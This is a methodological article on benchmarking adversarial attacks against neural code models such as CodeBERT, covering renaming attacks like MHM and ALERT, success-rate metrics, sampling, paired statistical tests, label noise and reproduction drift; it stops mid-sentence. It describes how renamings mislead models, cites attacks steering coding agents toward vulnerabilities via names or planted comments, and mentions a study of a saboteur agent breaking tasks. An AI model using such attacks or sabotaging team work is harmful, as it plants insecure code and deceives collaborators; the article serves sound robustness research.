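# Threats to validity when adversarial attacks on neural code models are benchmarked

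## How an adversarial evaluation of a code model works

A neural code model is a neural network that reads source code and returns a label, a score or a piece of text. Developers usually train one first on a large body of unlabelled code, for instance by hiding words and having it predict them, and then fine-tune it for a single task on a smaller set of labelled examples. CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter model from 2020, is a typical example and a frequent target of attacks.

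An adversarial evaluation measures how often a code model makes mistakes when someone changes a program in a way that should not affect the model's answer. The model under attack is called the victim model. Researchers take programs that the victim model handles correctly, run an attack on each, and report the share on which the attack succeeds. They use that share to rank attacks by strength and models by robustness.

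### Three tasks

Three tasks recur in this literature, and Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) use all of them in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*. In vulnerability detection, the model predicts whether a piece of code, often a single function, contains a security flaw. In clone detection, it predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In code summarization, it generates a short English description of a function.

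In vulnerability detection and clone detection, which are classification tasks, each input has one correct label, and the model assigns a probability to every possible label. Summarization has no single correct answer, so researchers compare the model's text with a developer's description, usually using BLEU-4, which measures the overlap in sequences of up to four words.

CodeBERT and its contemporaries are small by 2026 standards, and success rates against them describe a past generation of models, but researchers still measure attacks the same way. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, attack CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 on the same three tasks. *NameTrap* (2026) reports success rates for an attack that uses variable names to steer six AI coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, toward security vulnerabilities.

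### One function under two new names

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give an example small enough to follow in full. It is a C function from a vulnerability dataset that draws on two open-source projects, FFmpeg and Qemu:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

The function reports whether a buffer is empty, and a victim model built on CodeBERT classifies it correctly. The MHM attack renames the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in both places where it occurs, and the model then misclassifies the function. A second attack, ALERT, renames `buffer` to `queue`, which also makes the model misclassify it. All three versions behave the same when run. To a programmer, `queue` is a plausible name for an object with an offset, but `qmp_async_cmd_handler` looks like a pasting error. Naturalness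 is the degree to which a changed program looks like something a developer would write.

Renaming a variable is the most common semantics-preserving transformation, that is, an edit meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. If the changed program should get the same answer as the original but makes the victim model answer wrongly, it is an adversarial example. Write x for the original program, x′ for the changed one, y for the right answer and f for the victim model. Du and colleagues require three things:

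1. Wrong output: f(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y.
2. Valid syntax: x′ obeys the rules of the programming language.
3. Same behaviour: given the same input, x′ and x produce the same result.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), who introduced MHM in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, state the last condition for all legal inputs. No finite number of test runs can establish that it holds, and many benchmark programs are fragments that do not run on their own. Duan and colleagues therefore disclaim any formal equivalence between their changed programs and the originals.

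The conditions fit summarization badly because there is no label to flip. Du and colleagues instead count an attack as successful when the BLEU-4 score of the new summary falls to 0. Duan and colleagues use the same rule, but only where the summary scored above 0 before the attack. The rule is crude, since a correct summary in different words could also score 0.

Even when a change preserves a program's behaviour, the original summary may no longer be right. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, imagine a function `avg_velocity` that divides `distance` by `time`. If the function is renamed `density` and its arguments `mass` and `volume`, it still performs the same division. A model that now describes a density is correct, so Zhou and colleagues do not call the result an adversarial example.

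### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the model's error. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) uses these gradients to pick new variable names. It keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input, the reverse of ordinary training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit programs and read the model's outputs. Du and colleagues use only black-box attacks, arguing that outsiders seldom have a deployed model's parameters and that white-box attacks tend to suit only one model.

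Black-box attacks have different levels of access to the target model. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack score-based if it uses the model's confidence in each label, and decision-based if it uses only the label. A transfer-based attack searches for adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the target. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, using small models such as CodeT5+ to compute renamings that also mislead much larger closed models, including Gemini-3.1-Pro.

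### A renaming attack, step by step

MHM, short for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, is a score-based black-box attack. It first collects the names of the variables and functions that the code declares, which in the function above include `buffer` and `buffer_empty`. (Yang and colleagues allow only local variables.) MHM picks one of these names at random, then draws a random replacement from the candidate pool, the set of names a renaming attack may choose from. Here the pool comes from the vocabulary of the whole dataset, minus any name the snippet already declares. The attack replaces every occurrence of the original name and queries the victim model with the modified code.

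It must then keep or reject the change. Let p be the model's confidence in the right label before the renaming and p′ its confidence afterwards. MHM keeps the change with probability

min{1, (1 − p′) / (1 − p)}

Suppose p is 0.90. A name that lowers the confidence to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.20/0.10 = 2, so MHM always keeps it. A name that raises the confidence to 0.95 gives 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, so MHM keeps it half the time. Sometimes keeping a name that raises the confidence lets the search leave a dead end. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a systematic review, describes the probability of keeping a name as proportional to the fall in confidence, but an attack implemented from that description would never keep a name that raises the confidence. The rounds continue until the model's answer is wrong or the attack reaches a preset limit.

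Other attacks differ in where they get new names and how they search among them. ALERT, introduced by Yang and colleagues, uses CodeBERT or a related model to generate names that fit the surrounding code, then keeps those closest in meaning to the original. It replaces the most influential variables first, each time choosing the name that most lowers the victim model's confidence. If that fails, it uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates sets of renamings.

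ACCENT, from Zhou and colleagues, attacks code summarization models. It replaces each name with one of its few nearest neighbours in a word embedding, choosing the one that lowers the summary's score the most.

WIR-Random comes from *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2022). It ranks names by how much the model's output changes when each is replaced with the placeholder "UNK", then substitutes random replacements, starting with the highest-ranked name.

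Statement-level rewriting keeps names unchanged and alters the code around them, such as by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping two independent statements, or inserting a line that has no effect. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) study an adversary that can apply a sequence of such transformations in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. More recently, Duan and colleagues have a language model write the structural edits, and they rename identifiers afterwards.

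### The numbers that come out

The headline figure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (attacked programs for which the attack finds an adversarial example) / (all attacked programs)

The denominator is not the whole test set. Yang and colleagues, for example, attack only programs that the victim model classifies correctly and that contain at least one local variable. Robust accuracy has the larger denominator:

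robust accuracy = (test programs the model gets right and still gets right under attack) / (all test programs)

If the attack runs on every program that the model gets right, the two are linked:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Zeng and colleagues report that random renaming cut CodeBERT's accuracy at vulnerability detection from 63.68% to 22.71%. This is a relative fall of 64.34%, which is the ASR the formula implies. ASR and robust accuracy are not interchangeable, because robust accuracy also depends on the model's ordinary accuracy. At an ASR of 50%, a model with 98% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of 49%, and a model with 64% has 32%.

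Cost has its own measure:

average model queries = (total queries to the victim model) / (all attacked programs)

The query count is the number of queries an attack actually makes, while the query budget is the maximum it is allowed. Query counts can reveal differences between implementations that share a name. In its published pseudocode, MHM tests one new identifier name per round. Du and colleagues limited MHM to 100 rounds with 30 candidates in each and counted about 1,600 queries per program on average, so the version they ran must have tested many candidates per round.

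Older papers also use "success rate" for other quantities. Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of programs on which the model errs by the share of those changed programs that are valid code. For a rival attack borrowed from natural-language research, this lowered the rate from 92.5% to 10.3%, because most of its output did not compile. Zhou and colleagues multiply the relative fall in BLEU by the share of changed programs that compile. Their figure of 63.12% for one summarization model therefore means that its BLEU score fell by that much, and does not measure how many programs the attack defeated.

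### Four ways to be wrong

Software engineering researchers have a standard vocabulary for discussing whether a number like this supports the conclusion they draw from it. Cook and Campbell set out four kinds of validity in 1979, revising a scheme Campbell and Stanley had published in 1963. Wohlin and colleagues later adapted the four kinds to software engineering experiments.

Conclusion validity is about whether the data and statistics support a reported difference. If one attack scores 41% and another 38% in a single run on 200 programs, the gap is six programs, and a second run might reverse it.

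An evaluation has internal validity if the stated cause, and not some other difference in the setup, produced the result. A new attack that picks from 30 names may beat an old one that picks from 5 even if the new attack's search method is no better.

Construct validity is the extent to which a metric measures what it is said to measure. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023) defines a construct as a concept that cannot be measured directly and needs indicators to represent it. Robustness is such a construct, and attack success rate (ASR) is a poor indicator of it if some of the attacks counted as successes are renamings that broke the program.

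External validity is whether the result holds for other models, tasks, languages and attackers. A ranking obtained on CodeBERT with Java methods may not hold for a coding agent working on a Python project.

Papers do not always cover all four types of validity. Zeng and colleagues discuss internal, external and construct validity. They have no heading for conclusion validity, but they warn elsewhere in the paper that small fluctuations between runs can reverse the result of a model comparison.

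### The chain of decisions

Between the idea of an attack and a published ASR, researchers make a series of choices, and each can move the figure.

Researchers choose a dataset, a sample size, and which programs to drop before the attack begins. They rerun earlier attacks as baselines, and how they obtain these attacks determines the reproduction fidelity, which is how closely each rerun matches the original in code, settings, data and victim model. They decide which attacks to compare and give each one a candidate pool, a query budget and a stopping rule. Because most of these attacks make random choices, the researchers also decide how many times to run each one and how to report the spread of results.

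After the attacks finish, the researchers may or may not check that every program counted as a success still compiles and behaves as before. They choose evaluators, either people or language models, to judge whether the changed code looks natural, and write the question the evaluators answer. Finally, they decide what to claim. They measure the success rate on one sample of programs, with one victim model and one set of attack settings, but usually want to estimate a rate for a wider population. They have to specify that target quantity, called the estimand.

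## Which programs are attacked: sampling and filtering the test set

Both sampling and filtering the test programs can change the attack success rate (ASR). For code summarization, Du and colleagues started with the 10,955 Java methods in the test portion of the public CodeSearchNet dataset and drew 4,000 at random, to match the size of the test sets for their other two tasks. They skipped programs that the victim model already got wrong and, for renaming attacks, programs with no identifiers (the names of variables, methods and so on).

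### What each filter does to the denominator

A renaming attack cannot change a program that has no names to rename, so keeping such programs would add failures unrelated to the victim model. Keeping programs that the model already misclassifies would inflate the success rate, because an attack would "succeed" on them without editing anything. Du and colleagues exclude these misclassified programs to limit the influence of the model's performance on unedited code.

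Suppose a test set has 1,000 programs. The model gets 640 right, 20 of those 640 have no name to change, and the attack breaks 320. The same run then yields four different rates:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apply both filters | 320 / 620 | 51.6% |
| Drop only the programs the model got wrong | 320 / 640 | 50.0% |
| Keep every program in the denominator | 320 / 1,000 | 32.0% |
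| Count every wrong answer after the attack as a success | (320 + 360) / 1,000 | 68.0% |

The number of programs removed by filtering out those the victim model misclassifies depends on the model and the data. Du and colleagues' CodeBERT model was 98.70% accurate on the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of Java programs for testing vulnerability detectors, so the filter removed about 52 of 4,000 programs. Yang and colleagues report 63.76% accuracy for CodeBERT on Devign, a dataset of C functions from FFmpeg and Qemu. The filter therefore left about 1,742 of 2,732 test functions, from which they also removed functions without a local variable.

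Filtering a small test set can leave few programs to attack. Yang and colleagues also attacked models that identify the author of a Python file, using a test set of 132 files. All six success rates they report for this task correspond to whole numbers of files out of 109, which suggests that only 109 files were attacked. ALERT's 35.78% success rate against CodeBERT corresponds to 39 files, and the baseline attack's 19.27% to 21.

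### Two models, two sets of programs

Because the filter depends on the model's answers, it selects different programs for different models. GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also uses information about how data flows through a program, classified 63.65% of Devign's 2,732 test functions correctly, or about 1,739. CodeBERT classified 1,742 correctly, so the two models must share at least 1,742 + 1,739 − 2,732 = 749 correct answers, but they may not share many more. ALERT's success rates of 53.62% against CodeBERT and 76.95% against GraphCodeBERT were therefore measured on two sets of programs that may differ a good deal.

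The mix of labels can also differ between models. Duan and colleagues list 905 vulnerable and 837 benign functions as eligible for attack on CodeBERT, but 944 and 838 on CodeGPT. Their attack succeeded on more than 97% of both classes for every model, so the mix hardly mattered. It would matter for an attack that succeeds mostly on one class. One remedy is to compare models only on programs that all of them classify correctly, though this favours easy programs.

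Robust accuracy, which counts the whole test set, avoids the problem. For CodeBERT on Devign it is

0.6376 × (1 − 0.5362) = 0.296

or 29.6%. Now take an invented model with 90% accuracy and an ASR of 60%. It looks weaker by ASR, yet its robust accuracy is 0.90 × 0.40 = 36%. Such a model is not far-fetched. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 149 papers on AI for code with some experiments of its own, report cases in which higher accuracy may go with weaker robustness.

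The figure of 29.6% is slightly too low, because ALERT doesn't change functions that have no local variables and the model still classifies them correctly. If 5% of the correctly classified functions had no local variables, robust accuracy would be 31.3%.

Robust accuracy can also favour a classifier that ignores its input. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reports that 47.9% of Devign's functions are labelled "vulnerable". A classifier that always answers "not vulnerable" would therefore be about 52% accurate. No attack could change its answer, so its robust accuracy would also be about 52%, which is higher than that of both models above. Papers should therefore report ordinary accuracy, ASR and the number of attacked programs together, and compare them with this trivial baseline.

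Low accuracy also weakens the filter. As a rough model, suppose CodeBERT classifies some share of Devign functions reliably and the rest at random, with a 50% chance of being right. An accuracy of 63.76% then means that it classifies 27.5% of the functions reliably and gets another 36.2% right by chance. These chance successes make up more than half of the correct predictions that pass the filter, and small edits would probably flip many of them. This may partly explain why ALERT succeeded on 53.62% of the attacked Devign functions but on only 4.23% when Du and colleagues ran it against CodeBERT on the OWASP programs, though the language and the kind of program also differ.

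### How far off a sample can be

Each attacked program gives a success or a failure. If n programs are an independent random sample from a population in which the attack succeeds on a share p, the observed rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p, which gives the usual margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

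At an ASR of 40%, the margin of error is 6.8 percentage points with 200 programs and 1.5 points with 4,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many programs. The n in the formula is the number of programs attacked, not the number sampled. CodeBERT would classify about 128 of 200 random Devign functions correctly, and attacking only those would give a margin of 8.5 points.

The margin of error also depends on which population the rate is meant to describe. If Du and colleagues wanted the rate only for their own 10,955 summarization examples, a sample of 4,000 would cover more than a third of them, so the margin at a rate of 40% would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Attacking the whole test set would reduce it to zero. If they wanted the rate for Java methods in general, even the full test set would be a sample, and the ordinary formula would apply.

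The formula for the margin of error applies only if the programs are independent, and often they are not. Devign's programs come from two projects. BigCloneBench, the clone detection data that Yang and colleagues use, covers ten common functionalities, so its 4,000 test pairs contain many variations on the same few tasks. An attack tends to have the same result on similar programs, which makes the true margin wider than the one the formula gives.

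The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails in all 144 attempts, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the attack could never work. The Wilson interval, a corrected version, gives 0% to 2.6%, which is the range *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports for such a result against an AI agent. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails against harmful requests, uses Wilson intervals for the same reason.

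When success rates are very low, a few programs can determine how attacks rank. Du and colleagues compare ALERT with BeamAttack, their own renaming attack, on 2,954 Java functions from Juliet, a synthetic security test suite. Against CodeBERT, BeamAttack's success rate is 0.17% and ALERT's is 0.14%, or about five programs and four programs respectively.

### Why two attacks on the same programs need a paired test

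Researchers usually run competing attacks on the same programs, so the results are paired. Some programs are easier to attack than others, and the two attacks therefore tend to succeed or fail together. A statistical test that treats the two success rates as coming from separate samples overstates the uncertainty of the difference between them.

McNemar's test uses only the programs on which the attacks disagree. Here is an invented result for 200 programs:

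| | Attack B succeeds | Attack B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A succeeds | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Attack A fails | 4 | 106 | 110 |
| Total | 76 | 124 | 200 |

Attack A has an ASR of 45% and attack B 38%. The 178 programs on which they agree say nothing about which is stronger. Of the other 22, A alone breaks b = 18 and B alone breaks c = 4. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the 22 would be like a coin toss. The test statistic is

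(b − c)² / (b + c) = (18 − 4)² / 22 = 8.9

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.003. With so few disagreements it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 has a probability of 0.004. An unpaired test on the same totals gives 0.16, and would miss the difference. The 95% interval for the 7-point gap is about ±4.5 points with pairing and ±9.6 without.

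The same success rates can give different test results. If A alone had broken 50 programs, B alone 36, and both 40, the rates would still be 45% and 38%, but the statistic would be 14²/86 = 2.3 and the p-value 0.13. Readers cannot run the test from the two success rates alone, so papers need to report either how many programs each attack alone broke or the outcome for each program. McNemar's test also treats each outcome as fixed, but an attack that makes random choices may get different outcomes when rerun.

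Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack and ALERT on the same programs with the Mann-Whitney U test, which is unpaired. Both are renaming attacks that draw names from the same kind of model, so their outcomes are probably positively correlated. Ignoring the pairing then tends to hide real differences rather than create false ones. Duan and colleagues use a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two attacks' results at random within each program and counts how often the difference is as large as the observed one. They also apply the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a paper makes many comparisons. Their attack's lead over the best rival held in all nine combinations of task and model.

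Several recent papers on other attacks against language models report confidence intervals, paired tests or both. *Learning to Inject* gives a Wilson interval for every success rate. It also uses McNemar's test to compare its attack with the strongest baseline, and the attack does better with p below 0.0001 on three models (949 cases each) and p = 0.031 on a fourth (144 cases). *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) applies the same test to 164 programming problems that teams of AI agents attempted with and without a saboteur among them. In that test, b is the number of problems the saboteur broke and c is the number it accidentally fixed, and the paper uses the exact version when b + c is below 25.

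Pairing is impossible when the conditions use different tasks. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, planted insecure instructions in code comments and compared the results with ordinary coding tasks that had different surrounding code. With the planted instructions, 77.4–92.3% of outputs were vulnerable, against 1.7–5.1% on the ordinary tasks. Sampling error hardly matters with a gap that wide, but some of the gap could come from the difference in tasks. They also show how to support a claim of no difference, which takes more than a large p-value because a small sample easily produces one. They set a margin of ten points in advance and tested whether base models (86.5% vulnerable outputs) and instruction-tuned models (84.5%) differ by less than that.

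### Long programs are easier to break

A confidence interval does not correct for a sample that over-represents fragile programs. Du and colleagues found that the ASR generally rises with the number of identifiers in a program. If each name had an independent 5% chance of having a replacement that fools the victim model, the attack would succeed on 10% of programs with two names, 40% of those with ten and 64% of those with twenty. Real names are not independent, but having more of them still gives an attack more chances to succeed. Any selection rule that favours long or short programs therefore changes the ASR, even if it is only meant to save computing time.

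Splitting results can introduce the same effect. Du and colleagues report that MHM attacks renaming one identifier in a `for` statement succeeded on 16.11% of clone detection examples, against 11.08% for a `return` statement. But only 741 of the 4,000 examples had a suitable `for` statement, while 1,650 had a suitable `return`. Code with loops probably has more variables and more structure, so part of the gap may come from differences between the programs rather than the identifier's position. Comparing the two positions within programs that contain both would separate these explanations.

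Programs can also drop out after the attack. Duan and colleagues could run and check only 1,538 of CodeBERT's 1,742 eligible vulnerability examples, and they warn that the missing 12% may bias the result. The confirmed ASR was 97.57% among the programs they could check. Over all 1,742, it would be about 86% if every attack on the missing programs had failed and about 98% if every one had succeeded.

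### Duplicates and wrong labels

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, searched training sets for exact copies of vulnerable test functions, ignoring differences in formatting. The share of these functions with copies was 18.9% in CVEFixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. A model can classify such a function correctly from memory, so copies pass the correctness filter more often than new code does. Their effect on the ASR is hard to predict, because the model may be very confident about a memorised function or may fail to match it once a name changes. Duplicates within the test set make the ASR estimate less precise. If every program appeared twice and an attack always had the same result on both copies, 4,000 programs would provide only as much information as 2,000, and the margin of error at an ASR of 40% would be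 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.5.

Some copies of the same function have opposite labels. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that 2,707 of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul also appear with a non-vulnerable label, mostly in another of the three datasets. A model that predicts the same label for identical text must be right on one copy and wrong on the other, so the filter keeps only the copy whose label matches the prediction.

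Wrong labels are far more common than these conflicts. Most large vulnerability datasets start from commits that fix a security flaw and label every function the commit changed as vulnerable. But these commits often change other functions too. Fixing a buffer overflow may mean adding a size parameter to every call, and some commits also tidy up whitespace. Other wrong labels come from commits that did not fix a vulnerability at all, which account for 54% of the wrong labels Risse and colleagues found in Devign.

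Four audits checked samples of these labels by hand. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) sampled 70 examples per dataset, Ding and colleagues sampled 50, and Risse and colleagues sampled 100. The fourth audit is in *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name. The table shows the share of labels each audit judged correct.

| Audit | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
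|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | 80% | 54.3% | – | – |
| *DiverseVul* | – | 25% | 60% | – |
| Ding and colleagues | 24% | – | – | 86–92% |
| Risse and colleagues | 47% | 39% | 65% | – |

PrimeVul is Ding and colleagues' own dataset, with stricter labelling rules. A function counts as vulnerable if it was the only one the commit changed, or if the official description of the flaw points to it.

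Estimates of label accuracy in Devign range from 24% to 80%. This spread is too wide to be sampling error, since the Wilson intervals (roughly 14–37%, 38–57% and 69–88%) do not overlap. The audits used different definitions of a correct label. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* accepted a label if the function was relevant to the reported flaw, while Risse and colleagues accepted it only if the function was the source of the flaw. Risse and colleagues add that the earlier audit also covered functions labelled non-vulnerable, and those labels are more often correct.

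Zhang and Chen checked all 35,849 entries labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, rather than a sample, by having AI agents rebuild old versions of the software and try to trigger each flaw. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%. The rest remained undecided or could not be measured, so if the agents' decisions are right, between 57% and 81% of the labels are correct. Two authors reviewed 581 cases without seeing the agents' decisions, and their consensus matched at least 90% of the sampled confirmations and corrections.

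A wrong label can make an attack count as a success when it has corrected the model's prediction. For example, a dataset may label a harmless function vulnerable because a commit reformatted it. If the model also predicts "vulnerable", the filter treats the prediction as correct and keeps the function. If a renaming then changes the prediction to "not vulnerable", the attack counts as a success, although the new prediction is correct. At the error rate Risse and colleagues found in Devign, this could apply to about half of the attacked functions labeled vulnerable, if the filter keeps correctly and incorrectly labeled functions equally often. The change still shows that the model's prediction depends on a name. Researchers who want to measure only that dependence can count changed predictions over all programs, which requires no labels.

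Clean labels can leave few vulnerable functions to attack. Ding and colleagues measured StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, by its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable functions it finds. It scored 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul, which has cleaner labels. This result is from 2024 and may not hold for newer models. But if a model detects almost no vulnerable functions, an attack has almost none to hide from it, and the attack's success rate is calculated over very few cases.

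Duan and colleagues name the C part of Juliet as their vulnerability data, and *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* found every Juliet label it sampled to be correct. But the sizes of their training, validation and test sets, and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76%, are identical to those that Yang and colleagues report for Devign. Without an explanation for the match, it is unclear which dataset's level of label noise applies to their results.

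### When a small random subset is enough

Sampling greatly reduces the number of queries. ALERT needed about 2,700 queries per program against CodeBERT on the OWASP data, so attacking 4,000 programs takes nearly 11 million queries and attacking 200 takes about 540,000. If each query is billed, only the smaller number may be affordable.

A few hundred programs are enough to estimate an attack's success rate roughly and to distinguish attacks whose rates differ widely. At an ASR near 40%, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires about 93 attacked programs, five points about 369 and three points about 1,025. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which attacks models that read images as well as text, used 100 cases per model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, its attack succeeded in 64% of cases (interval 54.2–72.7%) and the best earlier attack in 20% (13.3–28.9%), so the intervals do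 not overlap. On Gemini-3.5-Flash, the rates were 85% and 84%, and the paper advises caution.

Smaller differences between attacks take more programs to detect, but running both attacks on the same programs reduces the number needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap in success rate, a researcher needs about 870 programs if both attacks run on the same ones and their outcomes differ on a tenth of them. With a separate sample for each attack, and success rates of 40% and 43%, the researcher needs about 4,200 programs per attack.

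The subset of test programs has to be random, and researchers should draw it before they see any results and use it for every attack. If programs vary widely in length, drawing a fixed share from each size group prevents the sample from being mostly short programs by chance. Even a sample drawn this way can miss rare successes. At ALERT's 0.14% success rate on Juliet, a sample of 200 programs would contain no successes about three times in four.

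## Reproducing earlier attacks from their papers

Researchers who propose a new attack compare it with older ones, so they need a success rate for each baseline. They can copy the number from the original paper, rerun the original code on the original data, adapt that code to new data or a new victim model, or rewrite the attack from its published description. A copied number is faithful to the original attack but comes from a different experiment. Rerunning, adapting and rewriting bring the attack into the new experiment, but each gives more opportunity than the last for the attack to change.

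| Method | What stays the same | What can drift |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the number | The original attack and its result | The new attack faces another victim model, test set and denominator |
| Rerun the authors' code | Attack code and data | Victim training, software versions, random choices |
| Adapt the authors' code | The search method | All of these, plus the parser, candidate pool, stopping rule and preprocessing |
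| Rewrite from the text | Only what the text specifies | All of these, plus every detail the text leaves out |

Even copying results from a paper can introduce errors. In their text, Yang and colleagues give the gains of ALERT's greedy search over MHM on three tasks as 13.76%, 15.71% and 11.01%. The first and third figures are differences in percentage points, but the second is a relative gain. On that task, clone detection, the rate rose by 3.15 points, from 20.05% to 23.20%.

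The parser determines which names an attack may change. The original MHM could handle only C, so Yang and colleagues extended it to Python and Java. Any MHM result on Java code therefore depends on an extension of the original, and a parser that finds more names gives the attack more chances to succeed.

Researchers who reuse an attack's stopping rule can lose track of where it came from. Yang and colleagues write that the MHM paper recommends 30 candidates per round but sets no standard limit on the number of rounds. They chose a limit of 100 after a pilot on 5% of their vulnerability test set, about 137 C functions, in which more than 95% of the successful attacks came before round 100. Du and colleagues also use 30 candidates and 100 rounds but credit both numbers to the MHM paper. They therefore apply a limit chosen on a small sample of C functions to Java programs as if it were MHM's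 original setting. The limit may be too low for clone detection, where the victim model is far more accurate and probably more confident.

### Rerunning released code

Good public code does not guarantee the same numbers. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, reran ReCode, a benchmark that edits the prompts given to code-generating models and checks whether the generated programs still pass their tests. One of its edits is back-translation, which translates the task description into another language and back. For CodeGen-2B-mono, a small model from before 2025, Liu and colleagues compare their results for this edit with ReCode's published ones. The rates convert neatly into counts out of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks:

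| | ReCode, as published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with the original prompt | 38 | 41 |
| Problems solved after back-translation | 35 | 41 |
| Problems whose outcome changed | 7 | 2 |

The original experiment and the rerun already differed by three problems before anyone edited a prompt, so half of the six-problem gap after back-translation was there from the start. The percentage drops in performance, 7.89% in the original and zero in the rerun, leave out this initial difference and suggest a disagreement about robustness.

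Liu and colleagues suggest dataset versions, tokenizers (the programs that split text into units for the model) and decoding strategies as possible causes, but did not test any of them. Their seed setting is another possible cause. They set "seed = 5" to match the design of ReCode, whose robustness score is a worst case. This could mean one random seed with the value 5, or five random variants of each prompt with the worst result counted, which can only lower the score.

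Two other results from the rerun look more like faults in the test setup than facts about the models. CodeT5 scored zero on every metric, so Liu and colleagues dropped it as invalid. They note that the ReCode paper also omits CodeT5 from its reported findings, although the replication package includes it. On prompts that included part of the solution, CodeLlama-7B solved 31 of the 164 problems before the attack and 92 after it, although the attack changed only the tabs and spaces used for indentation.

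Liu and colleagues conclude that CodeLlama is sensitive to tabs and spaces. That may be right, but an edit that triples a model's score also suggests that the format of the unedited prompts hurt its performance. Formatting may partly explain why CodeLlama came last in their robustness comparison on these prompts. Researchers should investigate an all-zero score or a large improvement under attack before reporting any other number from the same run.

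### One attack, two success rates

Clone detection with CodeBERT is the best case for comparing an adapted attack with its original. Yang and colleagues attacked the model with ALERT and MHM in 2022. Du and colleagues ran both attacks on it in 2023, using the same filtered version of BigCloneBench, as part of a comparison of five attacks.

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
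| ALERT | 27.79% | 14.48% |
| ALERT, greedy search only | 23.20% | – |
| MHM with ALERT's natural names | 20.05% | – |
| MHM with its own random names | – | 47.13% |

ALERT beats MHM by 7.74 points in one paper and loses to it by 32.65 points in the other. Two separate things changed between the papers.

To keep MHM's examples natural, Yang and colleagues deliberately restricted it to the same substitutes as ALERT and called this version MHM-NS. Their comparison therefore tests which search method makes better use of the same substitutes. Du and colleagues let MHM use random names, as originally intended, so they compare two complete attacks. Neither choice is a mistake, but a reader who sees only "MHM" in both tables will think the papers contradict each other.

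The rise from 20.05% to 47.13%, a factor of 2.4, may not reflect the random names alone, because ALERT's rate roughly halved between the papers with no announced change. If the unknown cause also halved MHM's rate, MHM with natural names (MHM-NS) would have scored about 10% in the later setup, and the random names would account for a factor of about 4.5. If the cause affected only ALERT, the factor of 2.4 could be right. Running MHM-NS in the later setup would have settled the question.

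### What could have halved ALERT's rate

As described in their papers, the two ALERT experiments are nearly the same. Both use 90,102 training pairs and 4,000 test pairs. Both papers give ALERT's settings as 30 candidate names and a maximum of ten genetic algorithm iterations or five times the number of variables, whichever is larger. Du and colleagues report that they changed only the data loading and a few parameters in the original code.

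Random choices in the search can't explain the gap. ALERT runs a greedy search first, and that search makes no random choices. In the original experiment, the greedy search alone succeeded on 23.20% of the attacked pairs. With the same victim model and the same names, ALERT should have scored about 23% in the rerun even if the genetic algorithm had failed every time.

The correctness filter explains little of the difference between ALERT's two success rates. The earlier CodeBERT was 96.97% accurate, so it got 121 of the 4,000 pairs wrong. Du and colleagues report a recall of 96.32% for their model. If this is an average over both labels, as their figures suggest, their model got about 147 pairs wrong. In that case, at least 3,732 pairs passed the filter in both experiments. Even if the remaining pairs widened the difference as much as possible, ALERT's success rates on the shared pairs would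 still be about 25% and 15%.

The second filter also differs, since the earlier paper requires a local variable and the later one accepts any identifier. Every Java method has a name, so the later filter may have removed nothing and left in programs that ALERT could not change. But this would halve the rate only if nearly half of the pairs lacked a local variable. That is hard to reconcile with the later paper's count, in which 2,858 of the 4,000 examples have replaceable names inside a `try` statement alone.

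Several possible causes remain:

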